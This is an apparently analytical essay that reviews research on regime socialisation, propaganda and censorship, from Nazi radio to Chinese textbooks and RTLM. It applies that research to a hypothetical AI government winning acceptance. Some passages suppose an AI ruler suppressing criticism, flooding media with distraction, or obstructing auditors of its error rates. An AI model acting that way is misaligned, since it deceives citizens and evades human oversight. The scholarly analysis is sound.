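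## What growing up under a regime does to political beliefs

If a country waited thirty years to vote on its AI government, roughly half the voters would have come of age under it. La Boétie expected such people to obey willingly, because they had never known anything else. Researchers have tested how far a regime can steer political socialisation, the process by which people acquire their political beliefs, especially when young. They have compared people who grew up under different governments, or under the same government with different schoolbooks.

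### East and West Germans after 1990

Germany's division was close to an experiment, because ordinary Germans did not choose which side of the border would become communist. East Germans lived under communism until 1990, when reunification put them under the same government as West Germans. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln (2005) found that East Germans still favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even after accounting for what each person stood to gain. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln calculated that East German views would take one to two generations to converge fully with West German ones.

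That estimate assumed that views would keep converging at the pace of the first surveys, but convergence slowed. In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to say that the state should provide for people who were unemployed, sick, old, in need of care or raising a family. By 2017 the gap on support for the sick was still about 10 points, and at the pace since 2002 it would take almost another century to close. Among people born after reunification, those with an East German parent favoured state support more than those without on two of the five questions, and being born in the east made no clear difference.

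NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* quotes two explanations that Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln offered for East Germans' political beliefs. Schools may have indoctrinated East Germans, or East Germans may have got used to a state that did a great deal. The second explanation doesn't require propaganda. If it is right, people who grew up under an AI government could come to expect a machine to settle their claims, even if the government never taught anyone to admire it.

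### Children in Nazi schools

The Nazis taught racial hatred throughout the school curriculum and in the Hitler Youth, which children had to join. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) looked for lasting effects in surveys from 1996 and 2006, more than half a century after the regime fell. It classed respondents as committed antisemites if they gave strongly hostile answers to all three questions that were only about Jews, such as whether Jews were partly to blame for their own persecution. About 4% of all respondents met that standard, compared with about 10% of those born in the 1930s.

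By their own account, therefore, nine in ten of that generation were not committed antisemites. But their answers were also more hostile on average, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. People born in the 1920s showed a similar average rise, but the men among them were no more likely to be extremists. Voigtländer and Voth think this is because many of the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died in the war.

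The teaching worked best where prejudice already existed. The increase was greatest in districts where many people had voted for antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912. Places with more radios, cinema seats or Nazi party members per head showed no extra increase, so Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and youth groups probably caused most of the rise. They reached this conclusion by elimination, because practically every German child went through the same schooling, which left no untaught group for comparison. Children born in the 1930s also lived through bombing and defeat, which may have affected their views, but that would not easily explain why the increase was greatest in districts with a history of antisemitic voting.

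### New textbooks in China

Researchers had a comparison group in China, where the government introduced new high school politics textbooks in different provinces in different years between 2004 and 2010. The education ministry wanted schooling to give students "a correct worldview". Only students entering high school got the new books, so two people a year apart at the same school could have studied different versions. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students from 29 provinces.

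An invented example shows how the staggered start helps. Suppose that in Hunan, trust in officials is 4 points higher among the first students to use the new books than among those a year ahead of them. In provinces that did not switch that year, trust rises by 1 point between the same two year groups. The estimated effect of the new books is then the other 3 points. This comparison removes lasting differences between provinces, as well as changes that affected young people all over China. Something else could still produce a false result, but only if it happened in the same year the province changed its books and affected the first students to use them but not those a year ahead.

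| What the government wanted students to think | What happened |
|---|---|
| Officials are trustworthy and bribery is uncommon | Views moved as intended |
| China is democratic, but democracy needs limits | Views moved as intended |
| Free markets need limits too | Views moved as intended |
| Chinese identity includes the ethnic minorities | No clear change |
| The environment deserves protection | No clear change, and a slight move the other way |

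Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, who change their behaviour or, in this case, mostly their stated opinion because of it. The median rate across all the questions was 8%, and on more than a quarter of them it was above 20%. Students who had used the new books were also less likely to have bought stocks or bonds, but they were not clearly more or less active in politics.

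65% of the students rated their trust in local government at 3 or lower out of 5, so at least some were probably not just repeating what they had learned to say. The new books also had no effect on trust in banks, foreign investors or people in general, which suggests that students had not just become more agreeable. How other Chinese teenagers reacted is less clear, because Peking University takes students who learn their textbooks exceptionally well but also has a reputation for liberal and critical students.

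Part of the effect may have come from facts the new textbook taught. The word "election" appeared twice in the old textbook and 120 times in the new one, and students who used the new one were more likely to know that villages elect their heads. Learning that such elections exist is a reason to think China more democratic, even if the book leaves out how little the elections decide.

### Whether good results earn lasting support

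People also learn about a regime by living under it. Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues (2023), in *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support*, used surveys of about 560,000 people in 110 countries to compare age groups that had spent different numbers of years under democracy. Ten more years raised support for democracy by only about 4% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). Nearly all of that increase came from years when the democracy was doing well, for example by avoiding slumps, corruption or armed conflict, and years under a failing democracy did not reliably add support. A year counted as successful on growth unless the economy did much worse than average.

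One survey question was whether it would be good to have experts, not the government, decide what is best for the country. This is the closest these surveys come to a question about rule by AI, and people who had lived under democracy for longer were more opposed to rule by experts. People who had grown up in a working democracy might therefore be the hardest for an AI ruler to win over, and resistance might weaken as they died.

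Acemoglu and colleagues found no sign that successful autocracies win support in the same way. They suggest that people may expect less of autocracies or may have already made up their minds about them, and that autocracies may hide their failures. But when Krishnarajan, Doucette and Andersen (2022), in *Early-Adulthood Economic Experiences and the Formation of Democratic Support*, looked only at the economy people had known between the ages of 18 and 28, they reported that people who had enjoyed good years under an autocracy supported democracy less for most of their lives, while those who had gone through a recession under one supported it more. Autocracies that shared their benefits widely also seem to have produced more sceptics of democracy than those that kept the benefits for a few.

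The two studies count different years of people's lives, which may explain some of their disagreement. Both measure support for democracy in general, and someone who did well under a dictator may think less of elections without wanting that dictator back.

Trust in the current government is separate from these beliefs and follows the economy more closely. Besley, Dann and Dray (2026), in *Growth experiences and trust in government*, combined surveys of 3.3 million people in 166 countries and found that those who had lived through more growth trusted their government more. Recent growth mattered most, while growth during people's formative years had no detectable effect. The link was stronger in democracies, although average trust was higher in autocracies. Claassen and Magalhaes (2022) similarly found that economic performance and violent crime changed how satisfied people were with the way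 democracy was working, but had little effect on whether they wanted a democracy.

An AI government that delivered thirty good years might therefore have less lasting support than its record would suggest. People would probably trust it while the economy grew and stop when it didn't. Established democracies can survive bad governments partly because many citizens support the system for reasons other than recent results, and because they can vote a bad government out without giving up elections, whereas removing the AI would mean replacing the whole system.

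### The generations communism had taught

By 1989, ruling communist parties had controlled schools for forty years in East Germany and about seventy in the Soviet Union. Neither state lasted beyond 1991. In East Germany's free election of March 1990, the communist party's successor won 16% of the vote, and an alliance that promised rapid reunification won 48%. In March 1991, about 70% of Ukrainian voters backed keeping the Soviet Union as a renewed federation. That December, after a failed coup in Moscow, more than 90% voted for independence.

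It would be easy to conclude that all that teaching had achieved nothing, but the German surveys suggest otherwise. Years later, some former East Germans said they had taken part in the protests and opposition movements of 1989 and 1990. Even they had been more inclined than West Germans, in 1997, to want the state to provide for people. Apparently they had absorbed much of the regime's view of what a state owes its citizens and still wanted the regime gone. They may even have judged it more harshly for failing by its own standard. (The high unemployment that followed reunification could account for part of their attitude, since the first of these surveys came seven years later.)

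Growing up under a regime can thus deeply affect what people expect from government, but it can affect their loyalty to whoever governs much less. The Ukrainian votes also show how quickly people can abandon an arrangement they recently endorsed once an alternative looks real. Some voters had probably never believed in the Soviet Union and had kept quiet about it, which partly explains why its collapse surprised so many people.

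### How a majority can change when nobody changes their mind

Public opinion can also shift as older people die and younger people with different views come of age, even if no one changes their mind. Demographers call this generational replacement.

The following numbers are invented. A country has the same number of adults at every age from 20 to 79, and everybody dies at 80. In year 0, an AI system takes over all decisions about benefits, and 20% of adults regard this as normal. Of those who turn 20 afterwards, 70% do. Nobody ever changes their mind.

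| Year | Adults who came of age after the takeover | Adults who regard it as normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% |
| 20 | 33% | 37% |
| 40 | 67% | 53% |
| 60 | 100% | 70% |

The halfway mark comes in year 36. By then nobody under 56 has dealt with a human benefits office as an adult, and those who worked in one are retired or close to it. Polls would show acceptance rising steadily, and a government could easily claim to have won people over, even though it had not persuaded a single opponent.

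Between 2002 and 2017, the gap between East and West Germans over state support for the unemployed narrowed, almost entirely because younger people replaced older ones. It narrowed by 6.8 points in the population as a whole, but by only 0.5 points among people who answered every round of the survey.

The result depends heavily on what the young believe. If parents in the invented country passed on enough of their doubts that only 45% of newcomers thought the arrangement normal, a majority would never hold that view. People can also regard something as normal without thinking it legitimate, as many do with corruption in countries where every permit requires a bribe.

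### What could carry over to rule by AI

The German finding about the welfare state probably applies best to AI, because people can get used to a service without accepting any ideology. Children who had only seen software decide who gets a flat or a pension would probably find a human official strange, and perhaps a little alarming, but they would not necessarily believe that the software had a right to rule.

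The Chinese result would apply to any AI government that controlled what schools taught. Such a government might not need to slant the textbooks much. An accurate chapter on how the country works would describe AI systems making the decisions, and could truthfully add that they made fewer errors than the officials before them. But the Chinese textbooks barely changed some beliefs, and most respondents in the Global Dialogues thought AI should never set the rules everyone lives under. It would be harder for a textbook to persuade students that their parents were wrong about this than to teach them something they didn't know.

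Nazi schooling is a poor guide to how well an AI government could shape people's beliefs, because Nazi schools built on hatreds much older than the regime, and there is no comparable tradition of wanting machines to rule. The closest existing attitude an AI government could build on is distrust of politicians, which is fairly common.

The research on autocracies leaves the most room for doubt. An AI-governed society without meaningful elections would count as an autocracy in these studies, but every autocracy they cover had human rulers, many of whom stole, or lied about the economy. People might give more lasting credit to a ruler that did neither. But they might be slower to credit an AI with good results if they couldn't check its figures.

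East Germans could compare their lives with those of relatives across the border. If most countries handed power to AI at about the same time, people born afterwards would have no neighbouring country to compare with their own, and would depend on older people to learn what rule by humans was like. What older people told them might depend on how AI had come to power. The political scientists Olar and Neundorf studied people who were at least 15 when their country became a democracy, and found that they supported democracy more if citizens had led the change and less if elites had. If AI rule followed the same pattern, people who had never been asked about it would think worse of it, and some of their children would learn that opinion from them.

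## When propaganda changes minds

Propaganda is communication by or for a ruler that aims to sustain its rule, whether or not the audience believes it. Children hear about their government from their parents and from the government itself, which has years to influence them in school while they know little about politics. Radio and television mostly reach adults who already have opinions and often know who controls the station, so it is a little puzzling that broadcasts ever change their minds.

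### How a biased source can persuade people who know it is biased

Suppose the mayor's brother owns the only newspaper in town. Readers expect its editors to flatter her, so they discount the praise. But if the editors have attacked her the few times she did something really bad, readers can at least infer from a week of praise that nothing that bad has come out.

The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out how far persuasion can go in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). Their example was a prosecutor trying to convince a judge, but the same numbers can apply to a ruler and its media. Citizens think the ruler is good with probability 0.3, and they will support it if that probability reaches 0.5. Without any news, they never support it. Suppose the media always praise a good ruler and praise a bad one 3 times in 7, and citizens know this. Praise then raises the probability to 0.5,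 so citizens support the ruler 60% of the time, even though it is good only 30% of the time.

Imagine 100 countries in this position, 30 with good rulers and 70 with bad ones. The media praise all 30 good rulers and 30 of the 70 bad ones. A citizen who hears praise therefore knows that she lives in one of 60 countries, half of which have good rulers. In symbols, the probability that her ruler is good is now

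0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

This is just enough for her to support it. Rulers win support in 60 of the 100 countries, although only 30 deserve it.

Completely honest media would win support for only the 30 good rulers. Media that praised every ruler would win support for none, because citizens would learn nothing from the praise and would still think their ruler was probably bad. A ruler therefore does best by tolerating some criticism. The citizens reason correctly but are no better off for having the news, because they now wrongly support 30 bad rulers instead of wrongly refusing to support 30 good ones.

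The model is most likely to fail if the ruler can't keep to the bargain. A bad ruler who is about to face criticism would want to make an exception and suppress it. If the media came to praise bad rulers 4 times in 7, praise would go to 30 good rulers and 40 bad ones. The probability that a praised ruler was good would drop to 0.43, and citizens who knew this would withdraw their support entirely. The ruler needs something to restrain it, such as editors it can't easily sack. An AI ruler might restrain itself by publishing the software that selects the news, provided that outsiders could check the software and the ruler couldn't secretly replace it.

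Citizens who start out more hostile are also harder to win over. If they saw only a 10% chance that the ruler was good, the media could praise just 10 of the 90 bad rulers before praise stopped working, and support would peak at 20%. A rival source would lower support too. Suppose honest journalists reached half the citizens in every country, and the two halves never spoke to each other. In the 30 countries where the media praise a bad ruler, half the citizens would learn that the ruler is bad, so average support across the 100 countries would fall from 60% to 45%.

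Real people also reason less carefully than these citizens. In an experiment by the economist Benjamin Enke (2020), participants estimated a number from several clues but saw only the clues that agreed with their first one. They knew about this selection, yet many acted as if the missing clues didn't exist. Rulers with an audience like that could get away with more than 3 lies in 7. But some people react to a source they detest by moving the other way, whereas in the model praise never lowers anyone's opinion of the ruler.

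### The persuasion rate

It is hard to measure how many minds a broadcast changes, because people choose what they watch. Viewers of state television may support the government because of the programmes, or they may watch because they already support it. Researchers get around this by comparing places where a signal happens to be strong with similar places where it is weak. They often express the result as a persuasion rate, the share of persuadable people whom a message wins over, as Cantoni and colleagues did for the Chinese textbooks:

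persuasion rate = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

Here T is the group with more access to the message and C is the group with less. For each group, y is the share that takes the action the message promotes, and e is the share exposed to the message. The term y0 is the share who would have taken that action without any message.

Suppose 44% of people vote for the ruling party in towns where the ruler's station has a strong signal, and 40% do where the signal is weak. In the strong-signal towns 70% of people listen to the station, compared with 30% in the others. Dividing the 4-point gap in votes by the 40-point gap in listening gives 0.10, so about one in ten of the extra listeners changed their vote. If 40% of listeners would have voted for the party anyway, only 60% could be persuaded, and dividing 0.10 by 0.60 gives a persuasion rate of about 17%. A 4-point difference between towns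 can therefore come from a station that wins over about one in six of the listeners who didn't already support the party.

Nobody can observe y0 directly, so researchers often use the share in the group with less access, as this example does. But some people in that group listen too. If one listener in ten changed their vote, 3 of the 40 points in the weak-signal towns came from the station, which makes the true y0 37% and the rate about 16%.

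Errors about who was listening matter much more. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan studied the arrival of Fox News in American towns and estimated that the channel had persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they measured the audience. The persuasion rate is also a net figure, so a broadcast that attracts as many people as it repels has a rate of zero, even if it changed many votes.

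### German radio changes hands

German radio offers an unusually good comparison because its political slant reversed while its audience stayed largely the same. In the last years of the Weimar Republic, the democratic government introduced political news that favoured it and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and his government used the same transmitters to campaign for the 5 March election.

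*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared voting in areas with better and worse radio reception. While the democratic government controlled the news, the Nazis' popularity grew more slowly where people could receive radio. That effect reversed in the March 1933 campaign, after only five weeks of Nazi control. The Nazis won 43.9% of the national vote.

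Stormtroopers also helped the Nazis by beating up opponents, and the police arrested thousands of communists during the campaign. But intimidation affected places with poor reception as well. It could explain the reversal only if it was worse where reception was better, even after accounting for those places being larger or more urban.

Once the Nazis were in power, radio helped them recruit party members. It also incited antisemitic acts and led ordinary citizens to denounce Jews to the authorities. Adena and colleagues found the strongest effects in places with a long history of antisemitism. Where antisemitism had historically been weak, the broadcasts instead reduced support for the Nazi message.

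Voigtländer and Voth found a similar regional pattern in the effect of Nazi schooling, but places with more radios did not have more antisemites half a century later. The two results can both be right. Someone who denounced a neighbour in 1938 may have acted out of hatred, or may have gathered from the radio that the authorities would welcome it, a motive that need not have outlasted the regime.

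### A television channel the Russian government did not control

In Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999, NTV, the only national television channel independent of the government, swayed viewers against the government. The Kremlin had helped to create a new party, Unity, a few months earlier, and the two main state channels promoted it and harshly attacked its rivals. About three-quarters of the population could receive NTV. Access depended largely on where Soviet engineers had put transmitters for an educational channel.

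*Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared areas with and without NTV. Where people could receive it, the vote for Unity, the government's party, was 8.9 percentage points lower, a very large effect given that Unity won only about 23% of the vote nationally. The combined vote for the major opposition parties was 6.3 points higher. Turnout was 3.8 points lower, so some people apparently lost faith in Unity without finding another party they liked.

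Enikolopov and colleagues calculated a persuasion rate of about 8% for getting viewers to vote for the opposition and roughly two-thirds for getting them not to vote for Unity. Most of the difference comes from who counts as persuadable, so the rates don't show that television is far better at putting people off a party than at attracting them to one. Nearly everyone was a potential convert to the opposition, including people who didn't vote, while only the much smaller group who would otherwise have chosen Unity could be put off it.

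A survey of individual voters makes it less likely that the areas simply differed in their politics. In an earlier version of the study, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2009) compared people who had said a month before the election that they would vote the same way, and reported that those who watched NTV were more likely to vote for the opposition than those who did not. The channel had less effect on people who knew more about politics or had other sources of political news, and more effect on pensioners, who watched much more television than people with jobs.

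NTV was independent of the government but not neutral, since its owner, Vladimir Gusinsky, favoured some of the opposition parties. Still, the result suggests how much a government can gain by being the only broadcaster. Voters in the areas without NTV had heard only one side of the argument about a party that hadn't existed in the summer, so they were not necessarily more loyal. In 2001 the state-controlled company Gazprom took over NTV.

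### Radio and killing in Rwanda

The most disputed evidence comes from Rwanda. In April 1994, after someone shot down the president's plane, extremists from the Hutu majority took over the government and set out to exterminate the Tutsi minority. By July, soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians had killed at least half a million people. RTLM, a radio station founded the year before by people close to the extremists, called Tutsis cockroaches and described killing them as self-defence.

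Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to estimate how much of the violence the radio station caused. Two villages in the same district might be equally far from the transmitter and equally high up, but a hill could block the signal to one of them. He calculated reception in 1,065 villages and compared it with the number of people later prosecuted for genocide crimes. Villages with full coverage had between 62% and 69% more prosecutions than similar villages with none. The effect seemed greater where fewer people could read and where Tutsis were a smaller minority.

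RTLM also appears to have influenced people who couldn't hear it. Militia violence was higher in villages whose neighbours within 10 kilometres had reception, probably because militia members went from one village to the next and recruited face to face. Counting both effects, Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 perpetrators to the station, or 10% of the total. About 22,000 of them belonged to militias, and he attributed 16,000 of those to broadcasts in neighbouring villages and 6,000 to broadcasts in their own.

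Prosecutions are an imperfect measure of killing, because a village where the killers left no witnesses might have had few trials. He therefore also used a household survey from 1999 and 2000, and found that surviving mothers in villages with RTLM reception had lost more of their children. He found no such effect on prosecutions from Radio Rwanda, the government's other, much less extreme station, so the violence seems to have been connected with what RTLM broadcast and not with owning a radio.

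The political scientist Scott Straus had been more sceptical. In *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?*, Straus (2007) examined who could hear RTLM, when it aired its most violent broadcasts, what they contained, and what perpetrators said in interviews. He concluded that the station was not a primary cause of the genocide, and that its broadcasts mattered only in combination with other circumstances. In a later version, Straus (2019) held the same view but accepted that RTLM had instigated some attacks, particularly in and around the capital.

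These findings conflict less than they seem to. If the station caused 10% of the participation, something else caused the other 90%, which is roughly what Straus argues. The interviews might also miss much of what Yanagizawa-Drott measured. A man whose neighbour talked him into joining a militia could truthfully deny that the radio had influenced him, even if the neighbour had got the idea from RTLM.

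But the 51,000 figure is very uncertain. The station's influence on neighbouring villages could have been only a quarter as large as the main estimate and still fit the data. An article announced by the American free-speech group FIRE questions whether the station contributed meaningfully. A map of radio signals shows only who could have listened, and about a third of households in the areas studied owned a radio. People listened in groups, so more than a third probably heard the station, but nobody knows how many more.

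It is also unclear how far RTLM changed what people believed about Tutsis. Its broadcasts made clear that the new government would not punish anyone for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and that Hutus who refused to take part might be treated as enemies. Militias and soldiers did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. A listener could have joined in because the radio had made him hate Tutsis, because he wanted his neighbour's cattle, or because he was afraid. Only in the first case would the radio have changed his mind about Tutsis, but all three would raise the estimated effect of the propaganda.

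### Russian television across the Ukrainian border

In 2014 many Ukrainians could watch Russian state television while Russia, having annexed Crimea, was backing an armed revolt in the east of their country. Hardly anyone could have thought these channels neutral. Ukraine ordered cable companies to drop them, but ordinary aerials near the border still picked them up. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (2018), Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas studied the channels' effect by comparing nearby voting precincts in the north-east where the Russian signal happened to be stronger or weaker.

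Russian television substantially increased the vote for pro-Russian candidates and parties in that year's presidential and parliamentary elections. A survey of residents suggested that most of the effect came from persuasion rather than from higher turnout among people who already sympathised with Russia. But the channels mainly persuaded people who already leaned towards Russia. They had less effect on people with strong pro-Western views, and pushed some of them further from Russia.

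Something similar happened in Croatia after its war with Serb forces in the 1990s. DellaVigna and his colleagues found in *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (2014) that Croatian villages within range of Serbian public radio gave more votes to extreme Croatian nationalists and had more anti-Serb graffiti. The programmes were meant for listeners in Serbia, but Croats who tuned in heard how their recent enemies talked among themselves and became angrier.

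### Who can be persuaded, and of what

In Germany and Ukraine, the same broadcast that won over sympathisers repelled some of the people who had most reason to dislike it. A ruler therefore can't assume that its opponents would support it if its propaganda reached them. If it has more sympathisers than determined opponents, propaganda can gain it votes overall while making the country more divided. If it has fewer, it might do better without propaganda.

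Most respondents in the Global Dialogues opposed letting AI set the rules, however accurate it was, so a campaign about AI's right to rule would be addressing people who had already rejected its main argument. Most people have no such settled view on whether an AI benefits office makes fewer mistakes than a human one, and they would be easier to persuade about that. An AI government that persuaded them might gain a good deal of tolerance without changing anyone's mind about who ought to rule.

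Credibility seems to matter as well, although its effect is harder to isolate. Rwandans regarded RTLM as a good source of news and were suspicious of Radio Rwanda. On the morning after the president's death, RTLM reported on what was happening while Radio Rwanda apparently played classical music. But RTLM was also far more extreme, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of its influence came from trust. The Ukrainian case suggests that it may be enough for some of the audience to think a source is on their side, even if it has no reputation for neutrality.

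An AI government might begin with an advantage here, because many people already trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. Someone who relies on a chatbot for medical questions may well believe what it tells her about the hospital budget. The advantage would last only as long as its answers proved accurate. Whether AI is unusually good at writing persuasive messages is a separate question.

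People would believe the answers longest where they had nothing to check them against. They can check some claims against a rival broadcaster such as NTV, or against their own experience. A tenant who has waited seven months for her housing benefit knows that the system is slow even if no opposition channel reports it. But if the government announces that its AI wrongly refuses only one claim in a thousand, she can't tell from her own refusal whether that is true. Australians who received Robodebt bills couldn't judge the scheme's error rate from their own bills either. Somebody would have to collect many cases and examine them independently, so a ruler who wanted people to believe its figures would have more reason to obstruct auditors than to argue with individual claimants.

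It is harder to say how much a ruler could achieve after silencing every rival, because all these studies depend on comparisons with places that the message didn't reach. If every village in Rwanda had received RTLM equally well, Yanagizawa-Drott would have had nothing to compare. The studies also covered short periods, from five weeks in the German campaign to about a hundred days in the Rwandan genocide. An AI-governed society could have a single source of official information that everybody used for decades. That might persuade more people than any broadcaster has, or people might learn to ignore it, as many did under communism.

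## How propaganda and censorship work without belief

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of persuasion, media that praise every ruler do not win them support, because citizens learn nothing from the praise. Yet many governments have run such media for decades. Their subjects often ignored or joked about the praise, but mostly went on obeying. Propaganda can apparently help a ruler even if few people believe it, and censorship works on many people who know it exists.

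### Praise as a show of strength

While Hafiz al-Asad ruled Syria, from 1970 to 2000, official media praised him as a father, a gallant knight and even the country's "premier pharmacist". The political scientist Lisa Wedeen reports in *Ambiguities of Domination* (1999) that most Syrians, including the people who produced these claims, did not believe them. She argues that the regime wanted people to act as if they revered Asad, whether or not they did. A shopkeeper who put Asad's picture in the shop window showed passers-by that one more person was complying.

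The absurdity of the claims helped, because people who repeat something sensible may simply agree with it. When they praise a former air force officer's skill as a pharmacist, onlookers will suspect that they don't dare refuse. In *Ambiguities after Asad* (2000), Wedeen adds that jokes about the cult could both undermine and support it. Laughing together showed people that others didn't believe in it either. But those who laughed and then carried the placards were still obeying, and they had reminded each other that everybody obeyed unwillingly.

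Economists call this kind of display a costly signal. Suppose a strong government can get its leader's portrait into every shop for 2 million pounds because shopkeepers obey. A weak government would have to send police to each shop, which would cost 10 million. If preventing protests is worth 5 million to each government, only the strong one will pay for the portraits. Anyone who sees them can infer that the government is strong, even if she hates the leader. The signal works as long as the benefit is greater than the cost to a strong government and smaller than the cost to a weak one, so it fails if weak governments find a cheap way to copy it.

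On this account, people hardly need to take in the message for propaganda to work. *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), a post on the blog Abandoned Footnotes, recounts the French historian Paul Veyne's example of Trajan's Column in Rome. Its carvings depict a war in 184 scenes, but nobody on the ground can make out more than the first two turns of the spiral. Veyne thought the column impressed Romans with its size, and that few of them ever tried to follow the story.

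For *Propaganda as Signaling*, the political scientist Haifeng Huang surveyed Chinese university students about their compulsory political education courses. Only 8% said they studied for them even somewhat actively. Students who remembered more of the material were no more satisfied with the government than similar students who remembered less, but they were more likely to think the regime was strong at keeping order and less willing to take part in dissent.

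Huang controlled for grades, family income and party membership, but he could not assign students to pay attention. Those who sit through dull lectures because they were told to may also tend to avoid trouble. His result also differs from that of Cantoni and colleagues, who found at Peking University that new school textbooks improved students' opinion of officials. A textbook may persuade pupils because it teaches them facts they didn't know, unlike a lecture they have heard many times.

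### What crude propaganda costs a ruler

Huang's later experiment gives better evidence because he randomly assigned who saw propaganda. For *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), he recruited 598 Chinese internet users in April 2016 and divided them into four groups. Three groups saw real examples of what he calls hard propaganda, meaning crude and heavy-handed messages. The first saw a gushing poem about President Xi Jinping with a photograph of a slogan pledging absolute loyalty. The second read an editorial attacking Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had criticised Xi's demand that the media be loyal to the Communist Party. The third read that 95% of overseas viewers had enjoyed a state television gala that Chinese internet users had widely mocked. The fourth group saw no propaganda.

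| Message | Change in opinion of China and its government (scale spanning 5 points) | Change in willingness to protest (scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Poem about Xi | −0.31 | −0.07 |
| Editorial against Ren | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| Report on the gala | −0.05, possibly chance | −0.06 |

People who saw the propaganda thought worse of their country and government and were more interested in moving abroad, but they were also less willing to protest. Some of them may have become more careful about what they told a researcher, but caution alone seems unlikely to explain the results, since frightened participants should also have praised the government. The effects on protest are small. The three messages together have a statistically significant effect, but individually only the editorial does.

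Crude propaganda therefore seems to produce more people like Tom, who kept to his water ration for fear of a fine, and fewer like Maria, who accepted the ration. Huang warns that this leaves a ruler exposed if its power weakens. People who obey a ruler because it looks strong have little reason to continue once it looks weak. Asad's son Bashar inherited power in Syria in 2000 and faced a mass uprising in 2011. When rebels advanced in late 2024, his government collapsed in less than two weeks, though propaganda was at most a minor cause.

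### Propaganda that people enjoy

Governments can also make propaganda that people like. Zhang and Liu (2025), in *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, describe a shift in China towards films, music, video clips and games with political messages. *Twisted Tongue* counts bad news from abroad as soft propaganda too, because it distracts people from problems at home and makes other systems look worse.

In *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, Daniel Mattingly and Elaine Yao showed more than 6,800 people in China real clips from television dramas, state-backed social media accounts and newscasts, all with nationalist messages. The clips made viewers angrier and more hostile to foreigners, in some cases for up to a week. They did not improve viewers' opinions of the government's performance or affect their willingness to protest.

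Huang's crude messages deterred people without winning them over, while the enjoyable clips made people more hostile to foreigners but didn't persuade them that the government was doing well. That hostility might still benefit a ruler, since people who despise the alternatives have less reason to want a change. An AI government could try the same by spreading news of bribery and delays in countries that humans still ran.

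### Fear, inconvenience and distraction

Censors can frighten, inconvenience or distract people, methods that the political scientist Margaret Roberts calls fear, friction and flooding in *Censored* (2018). Suppose an auditor discovers that an AI benefits office wrongly refuses one claim in twenty. The government could jail her. It could leave her report online but keep it out of search results and make the page take two minutes to load. Or it could publish forty cheerful stories about new flats on the morning her report came out. If it jailed her, everybody would learn that the report was worth reading, but many people whom the other methods kept from it would never know they had missed anything.

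The Chinese government uses all of them. It uses fear mostly against people with an audience. Ren Zhiqiang lost his social media account in 2016, and in 2020, after he wrote an essay that mocked Xi, a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison for corruption. Frightening every user who complains would take far more effort, and Roberts has found that people tend to get angry when they discover that censors have deleted their posts.

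### Which posts Chinese censors deleted

King, Pan and Roberts downloaded posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites before censors could get to them, then went back repeatedly to check which ones had been removed (*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, 2013). Censors deleted about 13% of posts, most of them within a day.

The researchers identified the cause of each sudden surge in discussion of a topic and compared the deletion rate during the surge with the rate at other times. The rate rose by an average of 27 percentage points when the cause was a protest or something else that could bring crowds together, and fell slightly when it was a government policy or ordinary news. Harsh criticism of the state and its leaders did not make deletion more likely.

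Some of the deleted posts weren't political. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation led people in Zhejiang province to rush to buy it, and censors removed much of the discussion. On a local website, they also deleted every post supporting an environmental campaigner, even though the central government supported him too. They probably did so because he had a record of organising people.

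Deletions can't show what happens to posts that a website's software stops before anyone sees them. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014), researchers therefore opened accounts on 100 sites and submitted their own posts, choosing at random which account posted what. They also set up a social media site and asked the software company's support staff how to censor it. The experiment confirmed that sites published criticism of top leaders, but that censors removed posts about real events that could lead to collective action.

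A government can gain from letting people complain, because it learns which local officials are causing trouble. An AI ruler could use complaints the same way. People who can complain freely may also feel less need to take further action.

Other scholars think that King and his colleagues overstated the tolerance of criticism. *Dilemma of Criticism* contrasts their explanation with research finding that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued in 2019 that the government had invited some of the surviving criticism through public consultations on its policies. The posts also date from 2011 to 2013, and Xi has tightened control since then. Ren's case shows that a famous person could by then lose his freedom for criticism, but it doesn't show what happened to the same complaint from someone with few followers.

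### Posts that change the subject

The Chinese government also adds social media posts of its own. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017), King, Pan and Roberts examined leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of fewer than half a million people. The emails contained 43,757 posts that workers had written as if they were ordinary members of the public. Nearly all the workers were government employees who apparently got no extra pay for posting, although journalists and academics had long believed that the government paid people to defend it in online arguments.

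The posts contained almost no arguments. About 80% were what the researchers call cheerleading, such as tributes to revolutionary martyrs or inspirational slogans. They also came in bursts. One evening in 2013, two and a half hours after an internal email about popular posts on riots in Xinjiang, the district reported producing hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development.

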